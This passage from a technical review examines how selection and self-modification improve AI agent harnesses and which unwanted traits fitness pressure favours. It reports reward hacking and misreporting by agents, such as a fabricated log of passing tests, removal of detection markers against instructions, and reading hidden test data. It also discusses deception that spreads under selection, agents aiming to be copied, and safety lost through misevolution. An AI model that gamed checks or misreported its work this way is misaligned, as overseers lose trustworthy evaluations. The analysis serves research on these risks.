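These comparisons largely rule out extra testing as the cause of the gains, because the competing systems had similar test budgets. To test whether the extra analysis was responsible, Yan and colleagues gave the outside model the same kind of summary, but based only on the parents' records. The best agent then solved 55 of the 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search, only one more than with Group-Evolving Agents, while the full method's best agent solved all 60. Separate summaries of every agent's record led to 56, so neither more analysis nor more records was enough by itself to match the full method.

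The ablations don't show that combining improvements from different lineages caused the gains. In one variant, the diagnosis used only the count of outcomes, without the observation or the list of files, and the best agent solved 59 of 60 tasks. A count such as "10 empty repairs out of 17" contains no part of another agent's design. From the count, the proposer can learn that a fault is common and worth fixing, which improves the diagnosis without recombining anything. Yan and colleagues ran this variant only once, so the result is suggestive at most.

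The family trees in the Polyglot runs support the same reading. The largest single gains were 17 to 19 tasks, starting from ordinary parents that had solved 37 to 42. Yan and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a diverse population or on a member with a rare skill, both of which the Fisher–Muller effect needs. In all three runs, the lineage of the best agents was in place by generation 2, when the outside model had only four or five records per task to compare.

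## How much have agents improved by selection, compared with agents that modify themselves?

Selection with a frozen model has raised agents' scores by between 3 and 50 points, and the largest gain came from improving a very weak starting harness. In the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, from 2025, a search with a fixed proposer achieved about 60 percent of the gain of a search whose agents rewrote themselves, at less than half the cost. Some lessons from that comparison no longer seem to hold with newer language models.

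### How DarwinX keeps or rejects an edit

DarwinX (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a Salesforce system that searches for better harnesses for Monet, the company's own agent. The language model is frozen, and the search can change the rest: prompts, memory, stored knowledge, tools, control flow and the agent's main loop. Zhang, Dai and colleagues write the proposer as a single function of a parent and a shared memory of earlier results. This places DarwinX on step 2 of the scale, although they group it with systems whose agents edit their own scaffolds.

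A new version has to gain more than it loses, and it may not lose much. Let Δₜ be the change from parent to child in the share of attempts that succeed on task t. The child qualifies if

g = Σ Δₜ > 0 and R = Σ max(−Δₜ, 0) ≤ δ

Here g is the net gain, R is the sum of the losses, and δ is the largest loss the developer tolerates. Suppose a child goes from 0 to 2 successes in three attempts on one task and from 3 to 2 on another. Its net gain is ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ and its loss is ⅓, so it qualifies if δ is at least ⅓. A child that newly solves five tasks but can no longer solve three others has a net gain of 2 and a loss of 3. A search based only on the average score would accept this child, but DarwinX rejects it unless δ is very large (at least 3).

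A language model then reads the child's runs and decides whether to promote or revert it. Before a promoted child can become a parent, it must pass further tests, including tasks its lineage has already solved. These retests guard against the winner's curse. Reverted versions stay in the archive because one may contain an edit useful in a merge.

The proposer usually works from failed runs, or from a comparison of good and bad runs on the same task. For tasks the agent has never solved, the proposer can also use a successful run by a stronger solver. Some of DarwinX's gains may therefore come from that solver's knowledge and not from selection among the frozen model's own ideas.

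### Results on four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Frozen model | Tasks used in the search | Tasks used for the final score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 89 | The same 89 | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld | Opus 4.8 | 94 | 41 others | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| WebArena-Infinity | GPT-5.5 | 300 invented requests | 1,260 others | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.8 | None | 500 | 80.8% (a different harness) | 84.2% |

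Zhang, Dai and colleagues summarise these results as an average gain of about 17 points. Most of that gain comes from WebArena-Infinity, and the other three gains average 6 points.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, the search and the final score used the same tasks, so the gain may not fully carry over to new ones. The starting agent also ran at the model's "default" effort setting and the evolved one at "high", so the harness wasn't the only difference between the two runs. Effort alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because another harness, Terminus 2, scored only 78.0 percent with the same model at a still higher setting. But OpenAI's Codex agent scored 83.1 percent at that higher setting, so selection brought Monet level with a leading product but not beyond it.

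The search added seven skills to Monet's harness, all for checking its work. The evolved agent works out what a finished task must look like and compares its output with that before it stops. It worked much longer on the six tasks that it newly solved, taking 22 turns instead of 11 and processing about four times as much text. On the 69 tasks that both versions solved, it worked only slightly longer, taking 13 turns instead of 12.

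Monet gained 49.5 points on WebArena-Infinity, where agents operate copies of web applications such as Gmail and PayPal. It began as a coding agent with a poor browser harness, and 43 of those points only brought it level with Browser Use, a standard harness built by people, which scored 86.1 percent with the same GPT-5.5 model. Part of the gain may also come from a change to the prompt. The original told Monet to work only through the visible interface, while the evolved prompt lets it fall back on the application's internal functions.

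That freedom could have encouraged cheating, so Zhang, Dai and colleagues audited the runs. They counted a success as a failure if the agent had broken the rules, such as by reading hidden test data or editing stored records directly. The audit lowered the starting agent's score from 53.0 to 43.5 percent and the evolved agent's from 94.4 to 93.0. Selection for task success made this agent break the rules less often, perhaps because it now had a permitted way to finish the tasks. The final tasks were also well separated from the search. The 300 requests came from the applications' documentation, a language model judged them, and one of the ten applications in the final test never appeared in the search.

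The harness evolved on Terminal-Bench repaired 421 of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, or 84.2 percent, without any further search. A different harness, designed for such repairs, scored 80.8 percent. The 3.4-point difference therefore shows that the evolved harness works well on new kinds of tasks, but doesn't measure how much evolution improved it.

### Merged branches or one main lineage?

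DarwinX was built to merge branches, but its largest gain, in the WebArena-Infinity search, came without merging. It kept 26 edits and reverted 36. It tried several merges and reverted them all, so the improvement came through a short main lineage.

The rule for merges may be part of the reason. A merged child has to solve every task that any of its parents solved. Suppose the parents solve 40 tasks between them, and the child has a 98 percent chance of solving each one. Its chance of solving all 40 in a single round of tests is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent, so more than half of such children would fail.

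The only evidence in favour of merging comes from TerminalWorld. Four specialised versions solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the 41 held-out tasks, and the merged harness solved 28. Zhang, Dai and colleagues see this as direct evidence for keeping a population, but one extra task is very weak evidence, and a Monet harness from before the TerminalWorld search began also solved 28. The gain over the official starting harness, which solved 25, is also uncertain. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in about 45 percent of such tests.

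The same search shows how much a selection score can overstate real ability. The score on the training tasks used for screening rose from 50.5 to 100 percent, but the final harness solved only 68.3 percent of the held-out tasks. Once variants score 100 percent, the score can't be used to tell which is better, so further selection on it is arbitrary.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the archive, the choice of parents and the merging separately. DarwinX therefore shows that this kind of selection system can improve a harness, but not which parts of the system are responsible. It also doesn't compare the system with an agent that edits itself.

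### The Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed proposer

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran their search both with and without self-modification, so the two can be compared. The search starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. It then creates 80 new agents, two at a time for SWE-bench and four at a time for Polyglot.

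1. It chooses a parent from the archive. An agent's weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where a is its score and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that scores 50 percent and has four such offspring has a weight of 0.10. An untried agent that scores 30 percent has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of one of the parent's failed runs, along with the benchmark's hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
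3. The parent carries out this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive, and promising agents get more tasks.

The frozen language models, the fixed search rules and the idea for each change all come from outside the agent. The agent modifies itself only in step 3, when it programs the change.

After the search had produced 80 new agents, the best one scored 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0 percent. On the 50 Polyglot exercises used in the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, and on the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The same agent scored about 7 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 exercises, as expected from the winner's curse.

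The table compares the full system with three reduced versions.

| Version | Who programs the change | Who can be a parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | The parent | Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed proposer | The starting agent, every time | Any agent in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | Only the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
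| No archive | The parent | Only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed-proposer version uses selection alone, which is step 2 on the scale. It has the same archive and rule for choosing parents as the full system, but the original agent programs all the changes, however good its descendants become. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, or 63 and 58 percent of the full system's gains of 30 and 24. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that it improved in the early rounds and then levelled off.

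The version without an archive uses self-modification with almost no selection. Each agent rewrites itself, and the new agent replaces it even if it scores lower, as long as it can still edit code. This version gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. In these experiments, selection alone helped far more than self-modification alone. The greedy version adds back a simple form of selection and recovers most of the loss.

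The fixed-proposer result counts less against selection if the proposer was weak, and this one was deliberately basic, with an editor that could only replace entire files. Of the 80 agents it produced, about 26 (32.5 percent) could still edit code, compared with about 41 of 80 (51.3 percent) in the full system, which left far fewer working agents to select from. A developer using selection alone could instead choose the best coding agent available and keep it fixed. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of replacing a weak proposer as better ones appear, which is probably larger than the benefit of replacing a strong one.

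The differences could also be partly due to chance. If both SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks, the largest set the search used, the 11-point difference is a little more than twice its standard error. The 10-point difference on Polyglot is five exercises, or about one standard error. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result is fairly stable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no such repeats for the fixed proposer.

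The budgets weren't equal either. Each search created 80 agents, but one run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run of the fixed-proposer or no-archive version cost about $10,000. Part of this difference may be due to the full system producing better agents, since an agent that fails the first 10 tasks isn't tested further. With another $12,000, the fixed-proposer search could have tested many more variants. Its early levelling-off suggests that these might not have helped much, but a single run isn't enough to tell.

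### Improvement without test scores

The no-archive result suggests that agents can't improve themselves without selection by score. ELITE, a system from Ren and colleagues, is evidence against this, because it merges compatible improvements without scoring them on tasks. Each of its ten rounds draws on up to seven separately written changes to build one successor, which replaces the old agent only if it passes the automatic checks.

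Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, running each search three times. All three methods used a newer frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and started from the same harness, which was similar to the basic one in the 2025 experiments. The two older methods selected agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during the search | Cost of a search |
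|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

The methods that used scores did slightly better on the tasks they used for selection. On the two other benchmarks, their agents ended within 1.3 points of where they started, while ELITE's agents gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. Overfitting to the 60 tasks may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere, without ever using those results, so the starting agent must have had faults that mattered especially there.

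Those faults were easy to fix. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven versions from one search's first successful round. Six scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent, up from 60.0, and the seventh scored 3.3. Choosing at random among the six would have achieved most of the search's eventual gain. At this stage, scoring was useful mainly for spotting the broken version, which takes only a few tasks.

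Scores still helped when the aim was the highest result on a particular benchmark. In one variant, Ren and colleagues tested all seven versions on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in every round and kept the best instead of combining them. In its only run, this variant reached 91.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, about four tasks more than ELITE, but scored lower than ELITE on both other benchmarks.

Another variant is easier to compare with the 2025 experiment because it produces one new version per round and adopts it whenever it passes the checks, which is almost what the Darwin Gödel Machine did without its archive. That version of the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 3 points on SWE-bench Verified. The new variant gained 21.7 points on SWE-bench Pro but nothing on the other two benchmarks. The benchmarks and checks differ, but the results most likely contrast because the newer model writes good changes more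 often and breaks the agent less often. Selection is more important when the model proposing changes is worse, because there are more mistakes to remove.

ELITE still needed some selection to improve its agents. Without the automatic checks, its final agents scored 59.4, 51.3 and 45.3 percent on the three benchmarks, below the starting agent on each. ELITE follows a single lineage, so one faulty successor damages every later agent. The checks can't detect an agent that works but performs worse than the one before it. In the search that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, two of the five accepted successors scored lower than their predecessors, and ELITE continued from them anyway.

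ELITE doesn't show that self-modification is necessary, either. A fixed outside coding agent could also write seven improvements and combine them, which would keep the process on step 2. Ren and colleagues didn't test a variant that replaces the evolving agent with a fixed one.

### How much of the gain comes from a better model?

A developer can also improve an agent by replacing its language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried this with both their starting harness and their evolved one.

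| Benchmark and model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

On Polyglot, changing the model in the starting harness raised the score more than the whole search did, and the evolved harness then added only 1.2 points. On SWE-bench, the newer model did no better than the old one in the starting harness but gained 9.5 points in the evolved harness. No single percentage can therefore describe the model's share of the gain. A harness can make up for a model's weaknesses, which makes it less useful once the model improves. It can also remove an obstacle that was holding back every model, and it is then more useful with a better model.

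Over a longer period, newer models have raised scores more than evolving the agents has. On the same 50 Polyglot exercises, the starting agent of 2025 scored 14.0 percent with o3-mini, and the similar starting agent of Ren and colleagues scores 64.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached only 38.0 percent after creating 80 new agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent of Ren and colleagues also scores 64.0 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for the evolved agent of 2025.

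Better models have also made the older benchmarks less useful for comparing methods. In 2025, a score of 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified was comparable to that of the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. By August 2026, the harnesses that Zhang, Dai and colleagues compared all scored between 80.8 and 84.2 percent. They cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who found that repeated runs of the same agent on this benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so chance could account for the whole gap between the harnesses. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also thought it likely that the models' training data included SWE-bench problems. Later searches have used harder tests such as SWE-bench Pro, where good agents still have room to improve.

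Evolved harnesses can still help strong models. With Claude Opus 5.5 and an established harness called mini-swe-agent, ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7 to 83.3 percent, on SWE-bench Verified by 8 points, and on Polyglot by 6. These results come from a single search. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluations can't separate improvements in a harness from the strength of the underlying model, and they built a test called Evo-Bench to separate the two.

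### A fair comparison would now be cheap

None of these experiments compares selection alone with self-modification on the same budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-proposer test comes closest, but one of its searches cost twice as much as the other. Ren and colleagues state that their budgets were not matched, and all three of their main methods let agents modify themselves. DarwinX can't be compared with either because its models, tasks and starting agent are different.

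At $22,000 per run, ten runs of each method would have cost several hundred thousand dollars, which was a good reason not to repeat the search. Ren and colleagues have since run the Darwin Gödel Machine on newer, cheaper models for about $45. At that price, ten searches in which agents rewrite themselves and ten with a fixed proposer would cost around $900, plus the cost of final tests on tasks that neither search had used. Another ten searches, with the strongest available coding agent as the fixed proposer, would show whether selection alone does worse because its proposer never improves or only because the 2025 experiment used such a weak one.

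## What unwanted traits does fitness pressure favour?

Selection keeps whatever raises the score, including traits that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a reviewer reads each agent's report on its repairs and counts the bugs that seem fixed. An agent can raise this count by fixing more bugs or by writing reports that make unfixed bugs look fixed. The developer breeds from the agents with the highest counts, so misleading reports spread along with good repairs. This can happen without any agent intending it, as long as agents with the trait get more offspring and the offspring inherit it.

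### Capability plus deception

Harris models this case by writing an agent's fitness as a sum:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is the fitness an agent gains through real capability, and f_D is the fitness it gains by deceiving its evaluators. An agent with capability 5 and deception 2 has a fitness of 7, so it beats an honest agent with capability 6. If each type starts with half the population and all offspring are exact copies, the deceptive type makes up 82 percent after ten generations. By then average capability has dropped from 5.5 to about 5.2, even though average fitness rose in every generation.

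Harris proves a stronger result for populations in which new types keep appearing. In these populations, capability and deception both rise to the highest levels the process can reach. The proof needs the locked copies and the upper limit on fitness from his earlier theorem, and it also assumes that agents inherit the two traits independently, so a deceptive agent is as likely as an honest one to produce a capable child. Every reachable level of capability can then occur with every reachable level of deception. In the example, an agent with capability 6 and deception 2 eventually appears, and its fitness of 8 lets it displace both older types. Mean fitness approaches its maximum, and because fitness is the sum of the two traits, both traits must approach their maximums too.

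This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose that writing misleading reports takes time away from repairs. In the example, the deceptive agent gave up 1 unit of capability for 2 units of deception and scored higher than the honest one. If it had given up 3 units, it would have scored 3 + 2 = 5 and lost. A developer can therefore work against deception by penalizing it, for example with random audits that deduct points for false claims. But the assumption could also fail in the other direction, because an agent that understands software well can probably write a more convincing false report.

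Harris also asks whether high fitness makes agents useful. If the average usefulness of agents at each fitness level is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average for the fittest agents. That average may be low, and it can hide rare disasters. If 999 of 1,000 top-scoring agents are worth 10 each and the last does damage worth 1,000,000, the average is about −990. A developer who inspects 20 of them at random has a 98 percent chance of seeing only good ones.

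Harris's remedy is to use objective criteria, such as performance on a computational task, instead of human judgment to decide which agents reproduce. If no person's opinion affects the score, misleading people no longer helps an agent reproduce. He accepts that *reward hacking*, raising the score in ways its designers did not intend, would remain.

### Cheating a test that no person marks

Reward hacking was common long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, by researchers who evolve programs. Many concern fitness functions that a computer calculated without human judgment. In one search for automatic bug repairs, a script compared each program's output with stored files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the script then gave out perfect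 scores.

Another case comes closer to deception. An experimenter had a population of digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

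These organisms had no concept of a tester, and no person judged them. An objective test still favoured behaviour that appeared only during testing, which would mislead anyone who relied on the results. Harris's remedy removes the reward for persuading a human judge, but it doesn't guarantee that agents behave the same way outside the test. The organisms gained more offspring by copying quickly outside the test, an advantage that bred agents may lack. If only the developer allocates offspring, and does so by test score, an agent's behaviour elsewhere doesn't affect its fitness.

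Language-model agents have also cheated automatic checks. Sakana AI reports that the self-editing agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes made up tool results. In one case, an agent wrote a log falsely showing that it had run its unit tests and they had passed. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

The researchers tried to use the search to fix this. They put special markers in the record of tool use, wrote a function that used the markers to detect invented results, and made its score the new goal. Many of the resulting agents addressed the problem. Others removed the markers, although the instructions forbade it, and one of them got a perfect score. The researchers caught this because the archive records every change in each lineage.

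This failure could also occur without self-modification, because a fixed outside model with permission to edit the same files could remove the same markers, and selection would keep the result. A developer can prevent it by blocking all edits to the markers and the scoring code. For the invented log, the defence is to have the evaluator run the unit tests itself and ignore the agent's account of them.

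### Different motives, same score

Even a tamper-proof evaluator measures only behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. Here, an agent's motive is whatever its choices reliably depend on, whether or not it has feelings. For example, three agents that repair bugs might have different motives. One chooses whatever makes the software work, another whatever makes the tests pass, and the third whatever gets its own configuration copied. The third also tries to pass the tests, because the developer copies agents that pass.

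If the tests are sound, all three can make the same repairs and get the same score. Their motives then do not covary with fitness, so by the Price equation, selection does not affect how common each motive is. That depends on the starting agents, the proposer and chance.

Faulty tests favour agents that try to pass the tests over agents that try to make the software work. Suppose that 5 percent of tests reject the correct repair and accept a wrong one. An agent that tries to make the software work then scores 95 percent, while one that tries to pass the tests scores 100 percent. If both types start in equal numbers and produce exact copies of themselves in proportion to their scores, the second type outnumbers the first by 13 to 1 after 50 generations.

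The agent that aims to be copied also scores 100 percent, so these tests can't distinguish it from the one that aims to pass. The difference might show only after deployment, when copying no longer depends on tests and the agent that aims to be copied has no reason to repair anything. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer needs situations where the motives lead to different actions, such as a task with a test known to be wrong and a reward for reporting it.

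### Breeding harnesses for safety and for harm

Safety can be a goal of selection. Rosser and Foerster ran AgentBreeder on a frozen model with three goals: skill plus safety, skill plus harm, and skill alone. For the safety score, each harness answered harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals, and a language model judged the answers against a list of principles.

The searches for skill plus safety ran for 20 generations on each of three skill benchmarks. For each search, the table compares the scores of the harness that Rosser and Foerster judged best overall with the highest score among the seven starting harnesses on each measure.

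| Skill benchmark | Skill: best start | Skill: evolved | Safety: best start | Safety: evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 78.0 | 62.0 | 40.8 | 86.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6 | 84.0 | 40.8 | 84.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 49.2 |

Rosser and Foerster summarise this as an average safety gain of 79.4 percent, with skill maintained or improved. That percentage is relative to the safest starting harness, and the average gain is 32 percentage points. The claim about skill doesn't fit the DROP search, where the chosen harness scored 16 points lower on skill than the best starting one. That search also found a harness with a skill score of 79.0, but its safety score was only 46.4.

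Selection for safety can also favour unhelpful harnesses. One harness from the GPQA search scored 95.2 percent on safety but only 49.6 percent on a separate test of helpfulness, where the starting harnesses scored between 85 and 87 percent. Rosser and Foerster note that such harnesses can score high on safety by refusing any question outside their field. They excluded these harnesses when choosing the best one. During the search, however, the harness with the highest safety score is always on the Pareto front of its cluster, so it can keep producing offspring however unhelpful it is.

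For the opposite goal, they reversed the safety score and ran ten generations with DROP as the skill benchmark. They never told the proposer to look for unsafe harnesses. The most harmful harness gave unsafe answers to 81.6 percent of the requests. It scored 67.7 on DROP, within the range of the starting harnesses, so its skill score alone would not reveal the problem.

Rosser and Foerster's results give little support to their conclusion that unsafe harnesses are easier to find than safe ones. The worst starting harness gave unsafe answers to 76.8 percent of requests, and the search raised this by 4.8 points, which is no larger than the margin of error on either figure. The most skilled harness from the same search gave unsafe answers to only 26.0 percent, far fewer than any starting harness. The safety scores also vary more than their margins of error suggest. The starting harness that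 assigns expert roles was safe on 18.0 percent of requests in the first experiment and, taking safety as the reverse of the harm score, on 53.6 percent in the second.

When the search selected for skill alone, safety rose slightly. Rosser and Foerster infer that ignoring safety creates no strong pressure in either direction.

### Safety lost as a side effect

In another search with a frozen model, selection for skill alone made the system much less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a program called AFlow to evolve a workflow (an arrangement of calls to a language model) for short programming problems. The search ran for 20 rounds and scored workflows only on programming. The workflows did not help write their successors, so the experiment is closest to step 2 of the scale.

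The winning workflow makes three independent attempts at a problem and then combines them. Shao and colleagues tested it on requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 percent with the original single-step workflow to 5.6 percent with the evolved one, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

They trace the change to the final step, which favoured detailed answers. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed text. A simple preference for answers over refusals could explain most of the change. If each of the three attempts has an independent 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, and the final step selects any answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, which is 0.363³ ≈ 4.8 percent of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6 percent, though real refusals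 probably cluster on certain requests, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a step that helps with programming by discarding empty answers would also discard refusals.

This doesn't contradict the AgentBreeder result, because the two searches selected for different skills. AgentBreeder's benchmarks reward a correct choice or a short answer, while a programming benchmark rewards complete code, which is also what malicious users request. Only one search has produced each result, so nobody yet knows how often selection for skill reduces safety.

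Shao and colleagues use the term *misevolution* for unintended harm from an agent's own evolution. Most of their evidence comes from agents that change themselves, without selection among variants. The table shows two experiments with memory alongside the workflow result. In all three, the model's weights did not change, and each fix was a short addition to a prompt.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the fix |
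|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past cases and feedback | Acts against users' or owners' interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the first experiment, a coding agent collected strategies during three rounds of ordinary software repair. None of the repairs involved malicious code, but the agent refused malicious code far less often when the strategies were in its prompt. Shao and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on past experience. They did not report a comparison with unrelated text of the same length, which would show whether the content of the strategies weakens refusals or any long addition to the prompt does.

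The second experiment resembles selection inside a single agent, because the agent repeats whatever earned good feedback before. A medical agent whose records linked reassurance with success told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these records for 40 cases, so the 71.8 percent measures how agents respond to misleading experience, not how often they acquire it. In a separate simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent developed the bad habit on its own. Its safety was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed.

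Models lose safety more gradually when their weights change. Shao and colleagues followed models that train themselves on coding tasks they invent. The share of safe answers fell steadily over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

Agents that add tools also inherit whatever the tools' authors put in them. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn these into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3 percent of them. Telling it to check each project's safety raised this to 69 percent, but almost a third of the malicious projects still ended up in its toolset.

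### Traits hidden in training data

A parent can also pass on a trait through data that doesn't mention it. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, researchers prompt a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trains on these numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes acquires the obsession and begins answers with phrases such as "Purrfect!"

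Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of training an adapter instead of the whole model. It studies only models with public weights, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' models, so it is uncertain whether the same explanation applies to the GPT models.

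For breeding, this matters only if offspring train on their parents' outputs. A frozen model can't acquire a preference this way, since reading a list of numbers doesn't change its weights. But a developer who trains each generation on the best parent's answers could spread a trait that no test measures. The parent might be selected for its skill at mathematics, for example, and its offspring would learn the hidden trait too. Filtering out mentions of the trait wouldn't help, because the data contains none. The developer would have to test each new model for the trait, which requires knowing what to look for.

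### New tasks and more goals

Testing programs on held-out tasks corrects for lucky scores, but it doesn't correct for a faulty evaluator. If the same script marks the new tasks, a program that deletes the answer files will get a perfect score on those too. To catch such a program, the developer needs a different kind of measurement, such as Rosser and Foerster's helpfulness test or Sakana AI's record of changes.

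It also helps to make the test resemble normal use. In the digital organism experiment, the experimenter tried this by giving the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms kept evolving faster copying, because some sped up only part of the time and so had a chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population, where the organisms could gain nothing by behaving differently.

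Selecting for several goals at once can preserve a trait that a single goal leaves out, as AgentBreeder's safety scores show. Rosser and Foerster believe that a second goal also improves skill, because it gives the search a clearer signal. Their results on this are mixed. The best DROP score was 79.0 with two goals and 72.3 with one, but on GPQA the search with two goals reached 39.2 percent and the search for skill alone reached 41.2 percent.

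A stricter rule could exclude harnesses like the one that refused too much. The developer would set separate minimums for safety and helpfulness, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. For example, a harness might have to answer at least 80 percent of harmless questions and refuse at least 80 percent of harmful ones. These minimums protect only the qualities the developer has chosen to measure, though, and a variant can still cheat on each measurement separately.

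### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

If the evaluator never changes, the search has unlimited time to find its weaknesses. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets evaluators evolve too. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. The system can change its agents, its evaluators and the component that edits them, which puts it on step 4 of the scale. The programs that run the search and record the scores stay fixed. The search runs in periods called epochs.

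1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents that depend on it.
2. Meanwhile, the search evolves rival evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known verdicts, such as human grades for mathematical proofs.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a higher cautious score on the anchor.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It scores an old agent again only when the search returns to it.

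The cautious score is a low estimate of the evaluator's true accuracy, which makes an evaluator less likely to win by luck. If it is set at the 5th percentile, an evaluator that judges 9 of 10 cases correctly gets about 0.64, while one that judges 40 of 50 correctly gets about 0.69 and wins. Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the chosen evaluator can be because of measurement error. If every evaluator's estimated accuracy is within 3 points of the truth and the highest estimate wins, the new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the old one.

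The most relevant test measured bias in AI reviewers of scientific papers. In a baseline search with frozen evaluators, based on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Selecting writing agents by such a reviewer's decisions would favour whatever features of AI-written text make acceptance more likely. In the new system, each time a reviewer was replaced, the search collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepts both kinds of paper at similar rates and agrees with 80 percent of the human decisions.

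The correction produces a reviewer that is less accurate overall than the lenient one, and the method rewards it for rejecting AI-written papers whether they are good or bad. The method equalises the acceptance rates of AI-written and human-written papers without establishing that they deserve the same rate.

Iacob and colleagues then compared the writers from the two systems at similar search costs, using four AI reviewers.

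| Reviewer | Papers accepted: baseline writer | Papers accepted: new writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's prompted reviewer | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from a Darwin Gödel Machine search | 12% | 43% |
| Lenient reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 81% |
| Strict reviewer from the new system | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

The new writer did better with every reviewer, so it hasn't merely adapted to its own reviewer. But no human reviewed its papers, and their acceptance rate ranges from 2 to 81 percent depending on the reviewer, so it's hard to say how good they are.

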